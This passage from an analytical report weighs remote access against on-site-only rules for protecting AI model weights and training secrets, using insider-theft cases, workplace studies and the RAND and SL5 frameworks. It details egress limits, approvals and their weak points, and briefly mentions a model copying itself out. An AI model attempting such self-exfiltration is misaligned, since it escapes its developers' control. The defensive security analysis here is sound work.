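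| Google, 2022 to 2023 | California and China | Designs for AI chips and data-centre software | Uploads to a personal cloud account | A late upload and news of his Chinese company | Only the upload from China, unless Google also blocked outside accounts |
| Twitter, 2014 to 2015 (partly alleged) | San Francisco and Saudi Arabia | Users' private data | Probably calls and messages | A warning from intelligence officials, according to press reports | Only the lookups from outside the office |
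| TSMC, before August 2025 | Away from the plant, according to press reports | Details of a manufacturing process | Photographs of a screen | Monitoring of file access | Probably, with a phone ban |
| Samsung, charged in 2025 (alleged) | On a controlled site | Manufacturing steps | Handwritten notes | An investigation years later | No |
| SK Hynix, 2022 | On a controlled site | About 3,000 pages of documents | Printouts | The company's printing records | No, unless guards searched bags |

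None of the six thefts involved model weights. Six cases are too few to show that weights are safe, and a company may never notice a careful copy. But the pattern fits how widely each kind of secret is shared. In every case the insiders sought information that people could read on a screen or hear in a meeting, and an on-site-only rule protects such information less well than it protects a very large file, such as model weights.

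Publication exposed several of the government leakers, but secrets stolen from companies are rarely published, because competitors use them quietly. The companies that found a theft themselves mostly relied on records of uploads, file access or printing. They can also keep upload and file-access records for staff who work at home.

### More access than the job required

Employees at both kinds of workplace could often see more than they needed. Twitter is the clearest example, because neither man's job required the data he looked up. The reported problems at OpenAI were a code repository that showed engineers the details of other teams' projects and a search tool that an engineer allegedly used to study executives' travel plans. Ding's job was to write data-centre software, but he also took documents on the design of chips and network cards. It is less certain that narrower permissions would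 have stopped him, because Google could argue that engineers need to know how a chip works to write good software for it.

The pattern is weaker at the chip makers. The engineers at TSMC and the researcher at Samsung seem to have used access that came with their work. A company can't withhold a manufacturing recipe from the people who have to improve it, so it needs other measures for them, such as alerts for unusual access to documents or limits on printing.

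Excessive access also helped Snowden and Teixeira, who worked in guarded government buildings under something close to an on-site-only rule. It contributed to thefts under ordinary remote work too, and neither arrangement fixes it. If each person with access has a 2% chance of leaking a secret, as in Nevo's illustration, cutting the number of people who can read it from 50 to five would raise the chance that nobody leaks it from about 36% to about 90% (0.98^5).

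An AI company can make that change with or without an on-site-only rule. It should be fairly easy for model weights, since few people need the raw file. It is harder for algorithmic insights, because researchers learn from one another's code and experiments. If a company decides that many people must have access, it can at least watch for behaviour that has no work-related explanation. An engineer who opens 5,500 strangers' accounts on a Sunday should set off an alarm, whether he is working on site or remotely.

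## Do people take more data from home or from the office?

Individual cases show how insiders steal, but not whether they steal more often at home. The study closest to a fair comparison, of traders at a London bank, found less misconduct at home, but little of the misconduct it covered resembled leaking a secret. The other evidence is weaker, and some of it seems contradictory only because researchers counted different things.

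### Traders sent home in March 2020

*Work-from-home and the risk of securities misconduct* (Cumming, Firth and colleagues, 2023) followed 162 traders at one of Britain's five largest banks from January 2019 to March 2021. Before the pandemic, nobody at the bank traded outside the office. Distancing rules then forced it to send many traders home, and it mostly decided desk by desk, without assessing who was more likely to commit misconduct. The researchers used door-pass records to split the traders into those who then worked from home on at least 98% of days and everyone else.

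They counted alerts from the bank's surveillance software, which flags suspicious trades and scans calls, emails and chats for signs such as deceptive language or the sharing of secrets. They included only alerts that had survived two rounds of review, which left 138 over 27 months. The bank used the same software and rules throughout.

The two groups might have differed from the start, so the researchers measured how much each group changed and subtracted one change from the other, a method called difference-in-differences. The table shows a trader's chance of at least one alert in a year of 220 working days, calculated from the study's daily rates.

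| Group | Before March 2020, all in the office | After March 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed in the office | 37% | 46% | Up 9 points |
| Went home | 19% | 13% | Down 6 points |

The gap between the groups widened by 14.7 points before rounding, mostly because of more alerts in the office rather than fewer at home. Office desks were at least two metres apart at the time and many colleagues were absent, so the result may not apply to a full office.

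During lockdown, the annual chance of a trading alert was about 38% for traders in the office and 7% for those at home. Part of this gap came from who was sent home, because the same two groups had already differed, at 32% and 16%, before anyone left the office. The headline on Tsipursky's (2023) commentary in *Fortune*, that bankers were five times less likely to engage in misconduct at home, matches the raw lockdown gap and doesn't account for the earlier difference.

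The estimate is also uncertain because there were so few alerts. A simple regression showed no statistically significant effect. In models designed for rare events, working from home roughly halved a trader's alerts relative to the office group, but the result was significant only at the lenient 10% level. For trading alerts alone, the result was significant at the usual 5% level. Traders in the office might have triggered more alerts because better equipment let them trade more, although the bank rejected that explanation in its own review.

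Market misconduct is an imperfect stand-in for theft of secrets. A trader has to manipulate prices through the bank's systems, so the software can detect the manipulation wherever the trader works, but a researcher can photograph a screen at home without triggering an alert.

The alerts about calls and messages are a closer measure of leaks, and the study found no effect of working from home on them. They rose from 8 to 12 in the office group and from 4 to 6 in the home group, a 50% increase in each. These 30 alerts in total are too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

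Cumming and colleagues could not test why trading alerts fell when traders worked from home, but they list possible reasons. Traders in an office pick up inside information over coffee and lunch, and they may feel less guilty about breaking rules when they see colleagues do it. Algorithmic insights also spread over lunch, so a researcher who works from home may have fewer to pass on, but could still leak the ones needed for the job.

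The study gives good reason to doubt that people behave worse as soon as they leave the office. It is much weaker evidence about spies. It also covers staff whose employer kept monitoring their trades and messages at home, so their situation was closer to controlled remote access than to ordinary remote work.

### Cases from before mass remote work

The 2004 volume of the *Insider Threat Study*, by the U.S. Secret Service and the CERT Coordination Center, covers 23 incidents at banks and other financial companies. Insiders acted on the premises in 83% of the incidents and during normal working hours in 70%. They used remote access from home in 30%, and in more than half of those they also acted at work. Only four of the 23 incidents were theft of intellectual property.

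In the 2005 volume, on sabotage, the U.S. Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center found nearly the opposite pattern. Of the saboteurs, 56% used only remote access, 35% acted only from the workplace and 8% did both. Most attacks took place outside working hours.

The likely reason is that 59% of the saboteurs had already left the organisation, many because they were fired, and could no longer walk in. In about a quarter of cases the employer had forgotten to cancel their access or had chosen not to. An on-site-only rule would have stopped most of these people, but cancelling their accounts and changing shared passwords on the day they left would have stopped many of them at much lower cost.

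The bank insiders, who are the closer match for a spy, were mostly authorised users with active accounts. According to a guide by CERT's researchers, excerpted by InformIT, people who steal intellectual property usually take information they already use in their job, and they usually do so at work during normal business hours.

All these cases date from 1996 to 2002, before mass remote work, so the selection effect that distorts the list of government leakers applies here too. Cumming and colleagues cite an estimate that 5% of full working days took place at home before the pandemic. If the same was true at the financial companies, home accounted for 5% of the working time but featured in 30% of the incidents, which would make an incident about seven times as likely in an hour at home as in an hour at the office ((30 ÷ 5) ÷ (83 ÷ 95)). The figure of seven is unreliable because it rests on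 23 cases and a borrowed estimate, but the calculation shows that the risk per hour could be much higher at home even though most incidents happened at the office.

One of the bank insiders told the researchers that he found it easier to act from home because he did not have to worry about anyone looking over his shoulder. In 2004, the researchers advised companies to let staff reach email and other non-critical data from home, and to consider restricting critical systems to people physically in the workplace.

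### Why two security vendors seem to disagree

Cyberhaven and DTEX both sell software that monitors how employees handle data. Cyberhaven's headline figure on remote work makes office staff look riskier, while DTEX's makes remote staff look riskier.

Cyberhaven's *The Cubicle Culprits* (2024) reports exfiltration incidents per million working hours, based on the activity of more than three million workers from November 2023 to January 2024. The last column, which Cyberhaven does not report, can be calculated from the other three because each overall rate is an average of the on-site and off-site rates, weighted by hours.

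| Working arrangement | Incidents on site | Incidents off site | Overall | Implied share of hours off site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-based | 12.8 | 65.3 | 14.9 | 4% |
| Hybrid | 9.1 | 16.2 | 11.8 | 38% |
| Fully remote | 0.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 98% |

Overall, office-based staff had 77% more incidents per hour than fully remote staff, but all three groups had more incidents per hour off site than on site. If everyone worked similar hours, the three groups together had about 15 incidents per million hours off site and 11 on site. Office workers therefore look riskier when Cyberhaven sorts incidents by the employee's usual arrangement, but the office looks safer when it sorts them by where the employee was at the time. If someone who normally works in the office copies files at home, the incident raises both the office workers' rate and the off-site rate.

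Cyberhaven reports that office-based staff are "510% more likely" to exfiltrate data when off site than when in the office. The off-site rate (65.3) is 5.1 times the office rate (12.8), so the increase is actually 410%. The off-site rate is also based on only about 4% of these employees' hours. They may open a work laptop at home mainly when they need to move files, perhaps before a trip or a change of job. In that case, being at home would not be the cause of the incident.

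The comparison between office and remote staff has a similar problem, because Cyberhaven did not match them by role or access. When the London traders all worked in the same building, those who later stayed in the office already had more than twice the daily alert rate of those who later went home. That gap is bigger than the one Cyberhaven found between office and remote staff, so Cyberhaven's gap could reflect what kind of employee gets to work remotely.

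Cyberhaven also counts any unapproved transfer of data out of the company, including an email sent to the wrong person by mistake. Its incident rates are inconsistent with its total. Three million people working full time for three months would work about 1.5 billion hours. At roughly 12 incidents per million hours, they would cause about 18,000 incidents, but Cyberhaven says it analysed 831,000. The rates may cover a narrower class of incident, though Cyberhaven does not say so. The ratios between groups may still be right if Cyberhaven used the same definition for each, but the absolute rates are unreliable.

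With those reservations, the figures give a rough idea of how much more an on-site-only rule could prevent than an attendance rule. The office-based employees in Cyberhaven's data came in every day but could still use their laptops elsewhere, much as they would under an attendance rule. About 18% of their incidents happened off-site. Removing the remote connection and keeping the laptops in the building could have prevented at most that share, and less if some of them would have sent the same files from their desks.

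The routes that data took also differed. Across all staff, removable storage accounted for 3.3 incidents per million hours off site and 1.3 on site. Wireless transfers to nearby devices, for example by AirDrop, were four times as common off site. Cyberhaven suggests that people avoid sending files to a personal laptop when colleagues are sitting beside them. The difference in removable storage is relevant to model weights. The figures are less useful for algorithmic insights, because the software cannot detect a conversation or someone photographing the screen with a phone.

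DTEX's *2022 Insider Risk Report*, which draws on cases the company investigated for customers in 2021, says that 75% of the investigations that led to criminal prosecutions "occurred from home". In a blog post announcing the report, DTEX wrote instead that 75% of prosecutions were "the result of remote workers". These statements are not equivalent, because an office worker can steal files from home in the evening. Cyberhaven's two ways of sorting differ in the same way.

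DTEX's summary of the report doesn't give the number of prosecutions or the share of work that staff at DTEX's customers did at home. That share was probably high. Most American office workers had to work remotely from March 2020 until summer 2021, according to INSA's *Managing Insider Threats in a Remote Work Environment* (2021). The table shows what DTEX's 75% would mean for different shares of work done at home.

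| Share of working hours at home | Prosecuted cases per hour at home, compared with the office |
|---|---|
| 50% | Three times as many |
| 60% | Twice as many |
| 75% | The same |
| 85% | About half as many |

The DTEX figure is therefore compatible with home being riskier than the office, safer or no different. Prosecuted thefts are also a small and unusual subset of all thefts. An employer needs good evidence before it goes to the police, and is more likely to have it for files copied from a monitored laptop than for notes carried out hidden in clothing.

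The two companies' figures do not conflict, because they measure different things. DTEX reports a share of prosecuted cases, without adjusting for hours worked, while Cyberhaven reports a rate per hour that includes accidents. If 75% of a company's prosecuted thefts happened at home and its staff worked 85% of their hours there, home would have most of the cases but a lower rate per hour than the office.

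### Whether warning signs survive the move home

Remote work could increase data theft by making it harder to catch, even if people are no more inclined to steal at home. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government, tested part of this idea with role-played thefts on a live corporate network.

In 2018, 150 employees on company premises searched for and collected sensitive information. In a 2021 experiment, another 150 did the same task remotely and also sent the information out. MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes how that experiment separated intent from activity. Some participants were told that the information was for a government customer, and others that it was for a competitor and that they should avoid getting caught. A third group, with deep expertise in cybersecurity, received the same malicious instructions as the second.

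MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) then compared 8,626 kinds of computer activity to find those that distinguished the malicious participants from the honest ones. Most of these warning signs worked for both on-site and remote employees, and most were visible only to monitoring software on the employee's computer. An employer that monitors its laptops therefore loses few of these signs when staff work from home, while one that monitors only its network misses most of them wherever staff work.

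The participants had no real motive and risked nothing if they were caught. The 2018 group did not remove any information, so the comparison covers searching and collecting but not exfiltration. MITRE also had a commercial partner with an interest in the subject, DTEX. The two jointly ran a study of how remote workers took data from a live network, completed in May 2021, which appears to be the same experiment. These limits don't make the result wrong, but it concerns how well software can detect a thief and does not measure how many people become thieves.

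Software also can't replace everything that colleagues notice. Security managers in government and business told INSA that supervisors and co-workers had more trouble noticing changes in behaviour when staff were dispersed. Monitoring tools set up for office habits also produced a surge of false alarms until someone adjusted them. Still, several companies thought their insider-threat programmes worked as well as before. One manager said video calls let the team complete more interviews in a short time, though INSA cautioned that video interviews may have revealed less than in-person meetings. The managers were judging their own programmes, and INSA gives no counts of incidents.

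Some of INSA's interviewees noticed more data hoarding early in the pandemic, when employees who feared for their jobs collected files that might help them find another. The hoarding declined as people kept their jobs, which suggests that fear of losing a job mattered more than working from home. Cyberhaven's figures also suggest this. Exfiltration rose to at least seven times its usual level in the 24 hours before a layoff, a far larger difference than the 77% gap between office and remote staff. An employer worried about theft might therefore gain more from restricting access before it announces job cuts than from changing where people work. But INSA's interviewees also had trouble recovering laptops from remote staff who left, and recovery is easier when laptops never leave the building.

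Remote workers may be more careful than office workers about outside attacks. In a 2023 study that they summarised in The Conversation, Nwankpa and Datta used a survey of 203 people who had recently moved to full-time remote work and 147 who worked in an office. The remote workers were more aware of security threats and said they took more precautions, after adjustment for factors such as age, industry and job position. The researchers think office workers may leave security to their employer.

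The respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and they reported their own behaviour. People who say they are careful may still fall for a fake login page, and the researchers do not know whether the extra caution lasts. The survey is relevant to careless insiders and the outsiders who trick them, but not to someone who intends to steal.

IT managers tend to take the opposite view. More than half of the 250 IT leaders surveyed by OpenVPN, which sells remote-access software, thought remote employees were a greater risk than on-site ones, ASIS International reports. More than a third had already had a security incident because of a remote worker's access. As ASIS describes it, the survey did not collect a comparable count of incidents caused by people in the office.

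### The missing comparison

The table ranks the evidence by how well it can show where people take more secrets. Studies with a comparison group come first, unless they measure something only loosely related to theft.

| Rank and source | Design and sample | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cumming and colleagues | Before-and-after comparison of 162 traders | Fewer trading alerts at home, no effect on communications alerts | Market misconduct is not theft of secrets |
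| 2. Cyberhaven | Monitoring data from over three million workers | Lowest rate among remote staff, but higher rates off site in every group | Includes accidents and does not match roles |
| 3. MITRE | Role-played theft by 150 on-site and 150 remote employees | Most warning signs worked in both settings | Tests detection, not how often people steal |
| 4. U.S. Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center | 72 case studies in two volumes, 1996 to 2002 | Bank insiders mostly acted on site, saboteurs mostly remotely | Old cases with no count of hours worked |
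| 5. Nwankpa and Datta | Survey of 350 workers | Remote staff reported more caution | Self-reported, and about carelessness |
| 6. INSA | Interviews with security managers | Fewer chances to notice warning signs, mixed views on results | Impressions without incident counts |
| 7. DTEX | Customer investigations in 2021 | 75% of those leading to prosecution occurred from home | No number of cases or share of work at home |
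| 8. OpenVPN | Survey of 250 IT leaders | Most thought remote staff riskier | Opinion |

None of these sources compares the rate of espionage per worker at home and in the office among people with the same role and access. MITRE's *FITRE*, an undated assessment of whether insider warning signs would work in remote settings, found no earlier research devoted to insider threats in remote work and called the statistics on real attacks poor.

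A fair study would assign some people in the same job to work from home and others to work on controlled premises, and would monitor both groups equally well. It would also have to be very large, because spies are rare. Suppose that one on-site employee in 10,000 steals secrets for someone else each year and that working from home doubles the risk. Researchers would need about 235,000 worker-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, and would expect to find about 70 thieves in total. A company with 5,000 staff, half of them at home, would take about 94 years to collect that much data.

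Even then, the researchers could count only the thieves who got caught. An employee who photographs a screen at home is less likely to be caught than one who does it beside a colleague, so the study could find fewer thefts at home even if more happened there.

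## Can controlled remote access protect as well as an on-site rule?

Nobody has a reliable count of how often people steal secrets at home, so the best way to compare the two arrangements is by which attacks each would stop. A fair comparison uses the best remote arrangement a company could build, rather than the poorly protected logins at Twitter and LastPass. For model weights, such an arrangement can protect almost as well as an on-site-only rule against everyone except leading states. For algorithmic insights, it falls short against less capable attackers too, because researchers at home have to see a secret to work on it.

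### A remote arrangement, step by step

Suppose a researcher tests a change to a model from home. The weights stay on the company's servers, as RAND requires from security level 2. They are encrypted there, and a separate system protects the keys. Someone who steals her laptop doesn't get the weights. Server administrators could still steal the weights, so the company needs separate controls for those administrators.

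Her laptop acts as a thin client, so she can't save files to it or lose them with it. It runs only approved programs, which makes it harder for malware to start. The company also bars personal devices, a rule that would have kept LastPass's work vaults off the engineer's home computer.

To log in, a remote worker plugs in a hardware key and touches it. The key's response works only for the web address that requested it, so a fake login page like the one that fooled Twitter's staff would collect nothing useful. RAND wants staff to use such a key for every sensitive action, or at least for any action taken more than about a minute after the last touch. The key does little to stop someone hired under a false identity, because an accomplice at a laptop farm can touch it whenever the person working from abroad asks.

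Once logged in, a researcher can use the model only through the copy-resistant interfaces that RAND requires at security level 3 and above. The simplest interface accepts text and returns the model's answer. The security team has to check each interface carefully. Even a function that returns one chosen weight is dangerous, because a thief could copy the model by calling it a trillion times. Many popular tools for debugging a model or studying its inner workings give full access to the weights, so they don't qualify as copy-resistant. A researcher who needs them can run them on a server that limits how much data can leave it, or in a sealed room with no network.

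An employee who wants to copy the full weights to another data centre needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. The system records each sensitive action in a log that staff can add to but not edit.

| Safeguard | Whom it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Weights kept on servers | Thieves who take or search a laptop | People with access to the servers |
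| Locked laptop or thin client | Careless staff, insiders who want to save files, much malware | Anyone who reads or photographs the screen |
| Hardware login key | Outsiders with a stolen password or a fake login page | An intruder who already controls the laptop, or a false-identity hire with an accomplice |
| Egress limit | Anyone sending weights out over the network | Small secrets, and drives carried out of the data centre |
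| Two-person rule | A lone insider, or an outsider with one hijacked account | Two people working together, or a careless approver |
| Logging | Nobody directly, though it deters insiders and helps to catch them | Theft that looks like normal work |

Logs help only if someone reads them in time, and nobody did at Google or LastPass. At level 3, RAND therefore adds software that looks for unusual activity and people who check samples by hand. At level 4, the logs go over a one-way link to a separate network, so an intruder who takes over the main system cannot erase them. These measures work the same way for staff at home, and MITRE's role-played thefts suggest that most warning signs on an employee's computer do too.

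### How tight an egress limit has to be

An egress limit works because the weights are so large that a thief runs out of time to copy them, even if nobody notices the theft. RAND gives several examples of limits, which vary widely in strictness. The table applies them to a one-terabyte model and to 125 gigabytes, which is a quarter of a compressed copy and the smallest useful part considered earlier.

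| Limit suggested by RAND | Time to remove 125 gigabytes | Time to remove 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3, a server that sends out 400 kilobytes an hour | 36 years | 285 years |
| Level 3, one researcher with 1 gigabyte a month | 10 years | 83 years |
| Level 3, 50 researchers with 1 gigabyte a month each | 2.5 months | 20 months |
| Level 4, 5% of the model's size a year across all connections | 2.5 years | 20 years |
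| Level 5, 50 gigabytes a month, with people reviewing every transfer | 2.5 months | 20 months |

The personal allowance protects against one dishonest researcher but not against an intruder who controls all 50 accounts and could take the smaller file in one season. A company with personal allowances therefore also needs a tight limit on the total. RAND suggests, as an example for level 3, a yearly total below 1% of the model's size. For a one-terabyte model, 50 full allowances would far exceed that. RAND also advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the file, since thieves may find new ways to compress it.

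At level 3, software can enforce the limit, but an intruder who takes over the software can lift it. At level 4, RAND wants hardware to enforce it, for example a cable that cannot carry more data than the limit allows. Thiergart and colleagues adopt the same idea for Weight Enclaves, their term for the isolated networks that hold the most valuable models. They also worry that a model might try to copy itself out, and a slow cable would limit that as well as theft by an engineer.

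A slow cable is a problem for remote desktops because a thin client needs a constant stream of images. At five megabits a second, eight hours of work would send out 18 gigabytes, more than a third of what RAND's level 4 limit allows in a year for a one-terabyte model. A company would therefore have to run the desktop on an outer network and use the slow cable to connect it to the network that holds the weights. The researcher's screen could then show the model's answers but not the raw weights, so she could not copy the weights by filming them as a series of dense patterns.

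The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about whether limits on output work. Some called them incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and said they would severely harm legitimate work. How well the limits work depends partly on how much data researchers need to take out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce that amount, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning and combining results before they leave the enclave. They warn that limiting output relies on the model being much larger than its useful output. If a small model became dangerous enough to protect, a company would need another method.

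The limit also protects only the weights. A competitor can use a model's answers to train an imitation, and a connection far too slow for copying the weights can still carry many answers. RAND proposes monitoring for unusual numbers and types of queries, which is as necessary for staff in an office as at home.

An on-site-only rule adds little to a well-enforced limit on outbound data, because terminals in the building need the same limit. Remote staff are safer in one respect, because they never go near the servers and so cannot copy data to a drive there and carry it out.

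### Approval from a distance

On-site work gives colleagues a chance to notice a theft, but a two-person rule prevents an employee from carrying one out without a colleague's help. The second person does not have to be in the same room. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would use threshold cryptography from ISL3, which splits a secret key into pieces held by different people or machines. For example, a company might require any three of five pieces to unlock the weights. A single dishonest administrator could not get around the rule by changing the approval software, because they would still lack the other pieces.

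RAND suggests that at level 3 no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. If each has a 2% chance of being dishonest, as in Nevo's illustration, there is a 33% chance that at least one is dishonest, a 6% chance that at least two are, and a 0.7% chance that at least three are. The last two figures are the relevant ones if dishonest people can find each other, for instance because the same state recruited them. Both are much higher than the 0.04% chance that two people picked at random are both dishonest. A company can make collusion harder by choosing the approver at random or rotating the job, which the federal guidance behind the standard by Thiergart and colleagues recommends.

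A remote approver sees a request from a colleague's account but cannot tell whether the colleague sent it. An outsider who controls two laptops could make a request from one and approve it from the other. RAND addresses this at level 4 by requiring a delay, for example of at least 24 hours, before anyone can change the code that controls access to the weights. If an attacker takes over several laptops at night, the delay gives staff a chance to notice the request the next day. Phoning the colleague would also help, if the approver knows their voice and dials a number already on file.

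For the most dangerous work, Thiergart and colleagues require both digital approval for operations on the weights and two authorised people in any room connected to the protected network. They see double approval as especially important because a private company cannot vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can. Someone working at home could meet the digital approval requirement but not the requirement for two people in the room.

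### The camera and the hijacked session

Two attacks remain possible even under a careful remote arrangement. An employee can photograph the screen at home, where nobody can see it happen, or an outsider can take over a laptop after its owner has logged in.

Software can block screenshots but not a phone held in front of the screen. Unusual file access exposed the alleged photography at TSMC, but monitoring for it would not catch a researcher who photographs documents she needs for her job. An egress limit does not help either, because even the strictest one in the table, 400 kilobytes an hour, would let through 80 screens of text in that time.

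A company that cannot stop staff from photographing their screens can still limit what the screens show. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company whose training team has found a much cheaper way to train models. Dr Chen, a researcher on the data team, needs to know how the method depends on the choice of training data. Without any controls, a colleague pastes the full method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, the training team gives her a summary that answers her question. At ISL3, the summary passes through a monitored channel, which raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material. At ISL4, two people have to approve the transfer, and her copy carries a mark that identifies her.

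A photograph of that summary would be worth much less than one of the recipe. But the training team still needs the recipe, and members who work from home can photograph it. Compartments reduce the number of people who can leak a secret from home, but they don't remove the risk from those who know it best.

A company can also try to trace leaks afterward. A mark hidden in a digital file may not survive if someone copies the text by hand, so at ISL4 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add "canary traps". Different people receive slightly different versions of a secret, such as a training recipe with one setting changed. If the altered setting turns up elsewhere, the company knows whose version leaked. This works only if the company sees the stolen version, and a competitor that uses the recipe may never reveal it. A change large enough to identify the leaker might also spoil an honest colleague's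 experiment.

Session hijacking is mainly a threat from outsiders, like those who took over the LastPass developer's login. A hardware key that requires frequent touches would have given them less time to act, but an intruder can read whatever is on the screen without a touch. At level 4, RAND wants staff to use stripped-down machines, such as Chromebooks, because simpler software has fewer flaws to exploit. That makes hijacking harder, though a state that buys or discovers unknown flaws may still succeed.

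An on-site-only rule has a clear advantage against both attacks if it comes with a phone ban and terminals cut off from the internet. This advantage doesn't matter much for model weights stored behind a slow network connection, but it matters a great deal for insights.

### What the security frameworks allow

RAND's two frameworks become stricter about remote work at different points. The table sets out what they say about where staff may work.

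| Level | Weights, according to RAND | Insights, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Remote access through a VPN with a hardware key | Remote access from devices that the company manages |
| 3 | Remote access through interfaces that limit copying | Remote access from company devices, with limits on copying and screen capture |
| 4 | No ban on remote access, but hardware limits on data leaving and no phones near the network | Only from a few approved, fixed offices |
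| 5 | In person and never alone, except for connections that a product in use depends on | Only from secured company premises |

At level 4, RAND sets the security boundary around the weights, not the staff. When the protected area is a whole data centre, the limits apply to every connection with the outside, which in RAND's definition includes the company's own offices. A researcher at headquarters is therefore a remote user, just like one at home. Home working may still be impractical at this level, because the company would have to keep phones away from its network and could not check for them in employees' homes.

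At RAND's level 5, however, the weights sit on a completely isolated network, and nearly everyone who works with them has to do so on site. RAND offers one alternative, a sealed hardware device that stores the weights and runs the model but cannot output the weights. People could then use the model from elsewhere, and no one, including the administrators, could copy it. RAND thought this would be far more robust than its other proposals. But in 2024 it knew of no such device for AI models and expected hard design problems, such as how to keep many devices working together.

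For insights, the change comes one level earlier, with ISL4's approved offices. A company could open a small guarded site in London for researchers who do not want to move to California. It could refuse connections from anywhere else, so a stolen password would not work outside that office. Guards could take phones at the door and search people as they leave. Moving researchers to a controlled room solves most of the camera problem while still letting them connect remotely. An outsider could still attack a machine in that office, which is one reason ISL5 requires a network with no outside connection.

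ISL5 may require on-site housing, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say would reduce unsupervised contact with outsiders and make it easier to protect people who know critical secrets. A similar arrangement at Los Alamos did not stop Fuchs or Hall from spying.

A company has to apply both frameworks to anyone who handles both weights and insights. If it chose level 4 for weights and ISL2 for insights, most researchers could work from home. If it chose level 4 for both, any researcher working on insights would have to come to an approved office, even though the rules for weights alone would not require this.

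### How the SL5 Standard treats satellite offices

Thiergart and colleagues write for companies that face a leading state's top-priority operations, yet they still allow staff to work away from the servers, possibly in a San Francisco satellite office. But nobody can connect from home, because every terminal has to be in a Red Zone. Entering one without an escort requires the highest of the company's five internal clearances, and cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment are forbidden inside.

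Each Weight Enclave has to stay in one building. Researchers in the satellite office work on the wider protected network and send code to the enclave, where it runs only after testing and approval. They cannot write and run code interactively inside the enclave. To move out more data than the slow connection allows, a company has to carry encrypted drives between buildings.

The links between buildings pass through at least two successive encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that this is enough, and list as an open question whether long-distance connections between enclaves can withstand attack by a state at all. If they cannot, links to satellite offices would presumably be in doubt too, and researchers in those offices might have to move closer to the data centre.

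The draft therefore controls rooms as an on-site-only rule does and adds the egress limits and double approvals of a good remote arrangement, because its designers do not think room controls are enough on their own. It is only a first draft, and no company has yet shown that it can work this way at full speed.

### What AI companies do now

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had switched on its ASL-3 protections, the third level on its own scale of safety measures. They include more than 100 security controls. Two people have to authorise access to model weights, employees' computers run only approved software, and limits on outgoing data protect the environments that hold the weights. Anthropic called those limits "preliminary", and said in a longer report that it might change the ASL-3 measures as it learned more.

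None of these controls depends on where an employee sits. They resemble parts of RAND's level 3, and Anthropic aimed them mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They are evidence that a leading company considers egress limits practical, which some of RAND's experts had doubted a year earlier, but not that the limits would stop a foreign intelligence service.

OpenAI's tented spaces and Meta's restricted building serve another purpose, which is to keep employees away from colleagues' work. This protects insights that people could otherwise pick up by walking past a whiteboard. But a tented space gives little protection if the people inside can open the same documents at home. A company that wants the full benefit has to restrict remote access to those documents as well as entry to the space.

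### How governments reach secrets from a distance

Governments have more experience with this problem and have sometimes addressed it without a SCIF. The National Security Agency's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme lets agencies protect secret data with ordinary commercial products if they use two independent layers of encryption. A laptop or phone sets up one encrypted tunnel inside another, each with a different product, and can then reach a classified network over an ordinary internet connection. The Defense Department has issued devices that reach its Secret-level network this way. Thiergart and colleagues took their rule about two encryption devices from the NSA programme.

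Two tunnels protect the connection, but an official who opens a secret document at home can still photograph it, and a visitor can read it over the official's shoulder. Agencies accept that risk for some material at the Secret level and generally keep their most sensitive intelligence in secure facilities called SCIFs. The government has built SCIFs in the homes of a few very senior officials, but this is too expensive for ordinary staff.

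Another option is to let staff work off-site on tasks that don't require secret information. *Moving to the Unclassified* (2018), a RAND study by Cortney Weinbaum and colleagues, examined how intelligence agencies could let staff do some of their work at unclassified sites. An analyst who reads foreign newspapers or a programmer who writes general-purpose software may not need secret data for much of the week. Similarly, a researcher at an AI company could read published papers or test ideas on small public models from home, and come in only for work that involves the company's own methods. However, a researcher who knows those secret methods may reveal part of them by choosing which experiments to run on public models.

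The intelligence officer working alone in Colorado is an example of a third arrangement, which is closer to ISL4 than to working from home. Government practice therefore supports remote access to moderately sensitive material, and long-distance work between secure rooms for more sensitive material. It offers little support for opening the most valuable secrets in a private home.

### The answer for each attacker

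The table compares well-run remote access from home with an on-site-only rule. The comparison is based on how the safeguards work and on expert judgement, because no company has tested both against the same attackers.

| Attacker | Does remote access protect weights as well? | Does it protect insights as well? |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 and OC2, amateurs and individual professionals | Yes | Nearly |
| OC3, criminal groups and disgruntled employees | Yes, with a strict egress limit | Nearly against outsiders, but not against an insider with a camera |
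| OC4, most operations by foreign intelligence agencies | Probably, if hardware enforces the limit | No, though access from approved offices comes much closer |
| OC5, top-priority operations by leading states | No | No |

Hardware keys and locked laptops remove the easy ways in for amateur attackers and professionals working alone. An on-site-only rule would remove a few more ways in, but these attackers usually have weaker targets to choose from.

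At OC3, controlled remote access protects weights better than insights. A disgruntled researcher at home cannot send out a terabyte of weights, because the connection would take decades to carry it and the researcher cannot approve a copy alone. But photographing a training method takes only a second. An on-site-only rule with a phone ban would make that harder, although the researcher could still remember the method or copy it by hand, as Laatsch did at his desk. The on-site rule therefore does protect insights better, but by less than the contrast between an unwatched flat and a guarded room suggests.

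Protection against a foreign intelligence agency depends heavily on whether software or a physical cable enforces the egress limit. An agency may well take over several laptops, which would let it use the model and study the code around it. A hardware limit would still keep it from removing the weights quickly over the network. The agency would then have more reason to target the data centre's staff, who need to work on site under either arrangement. If it wants insights rather than weights, the hijacked laptops may already contain or display them.

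At OC5, a company has to assume that a leading state can defeat any device connected to the internet. In 2024, RAND did not think standard products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Removing the connection forces the state to recruit someone or enter a building, but it does not make the company safe.

A company could let most staff use its models from home through a restricted interface, and require only the few dozen people who know a complete training recipe to work on it in a guarded office. Sharing the recipe with fewer people would let more staff keep working from home.

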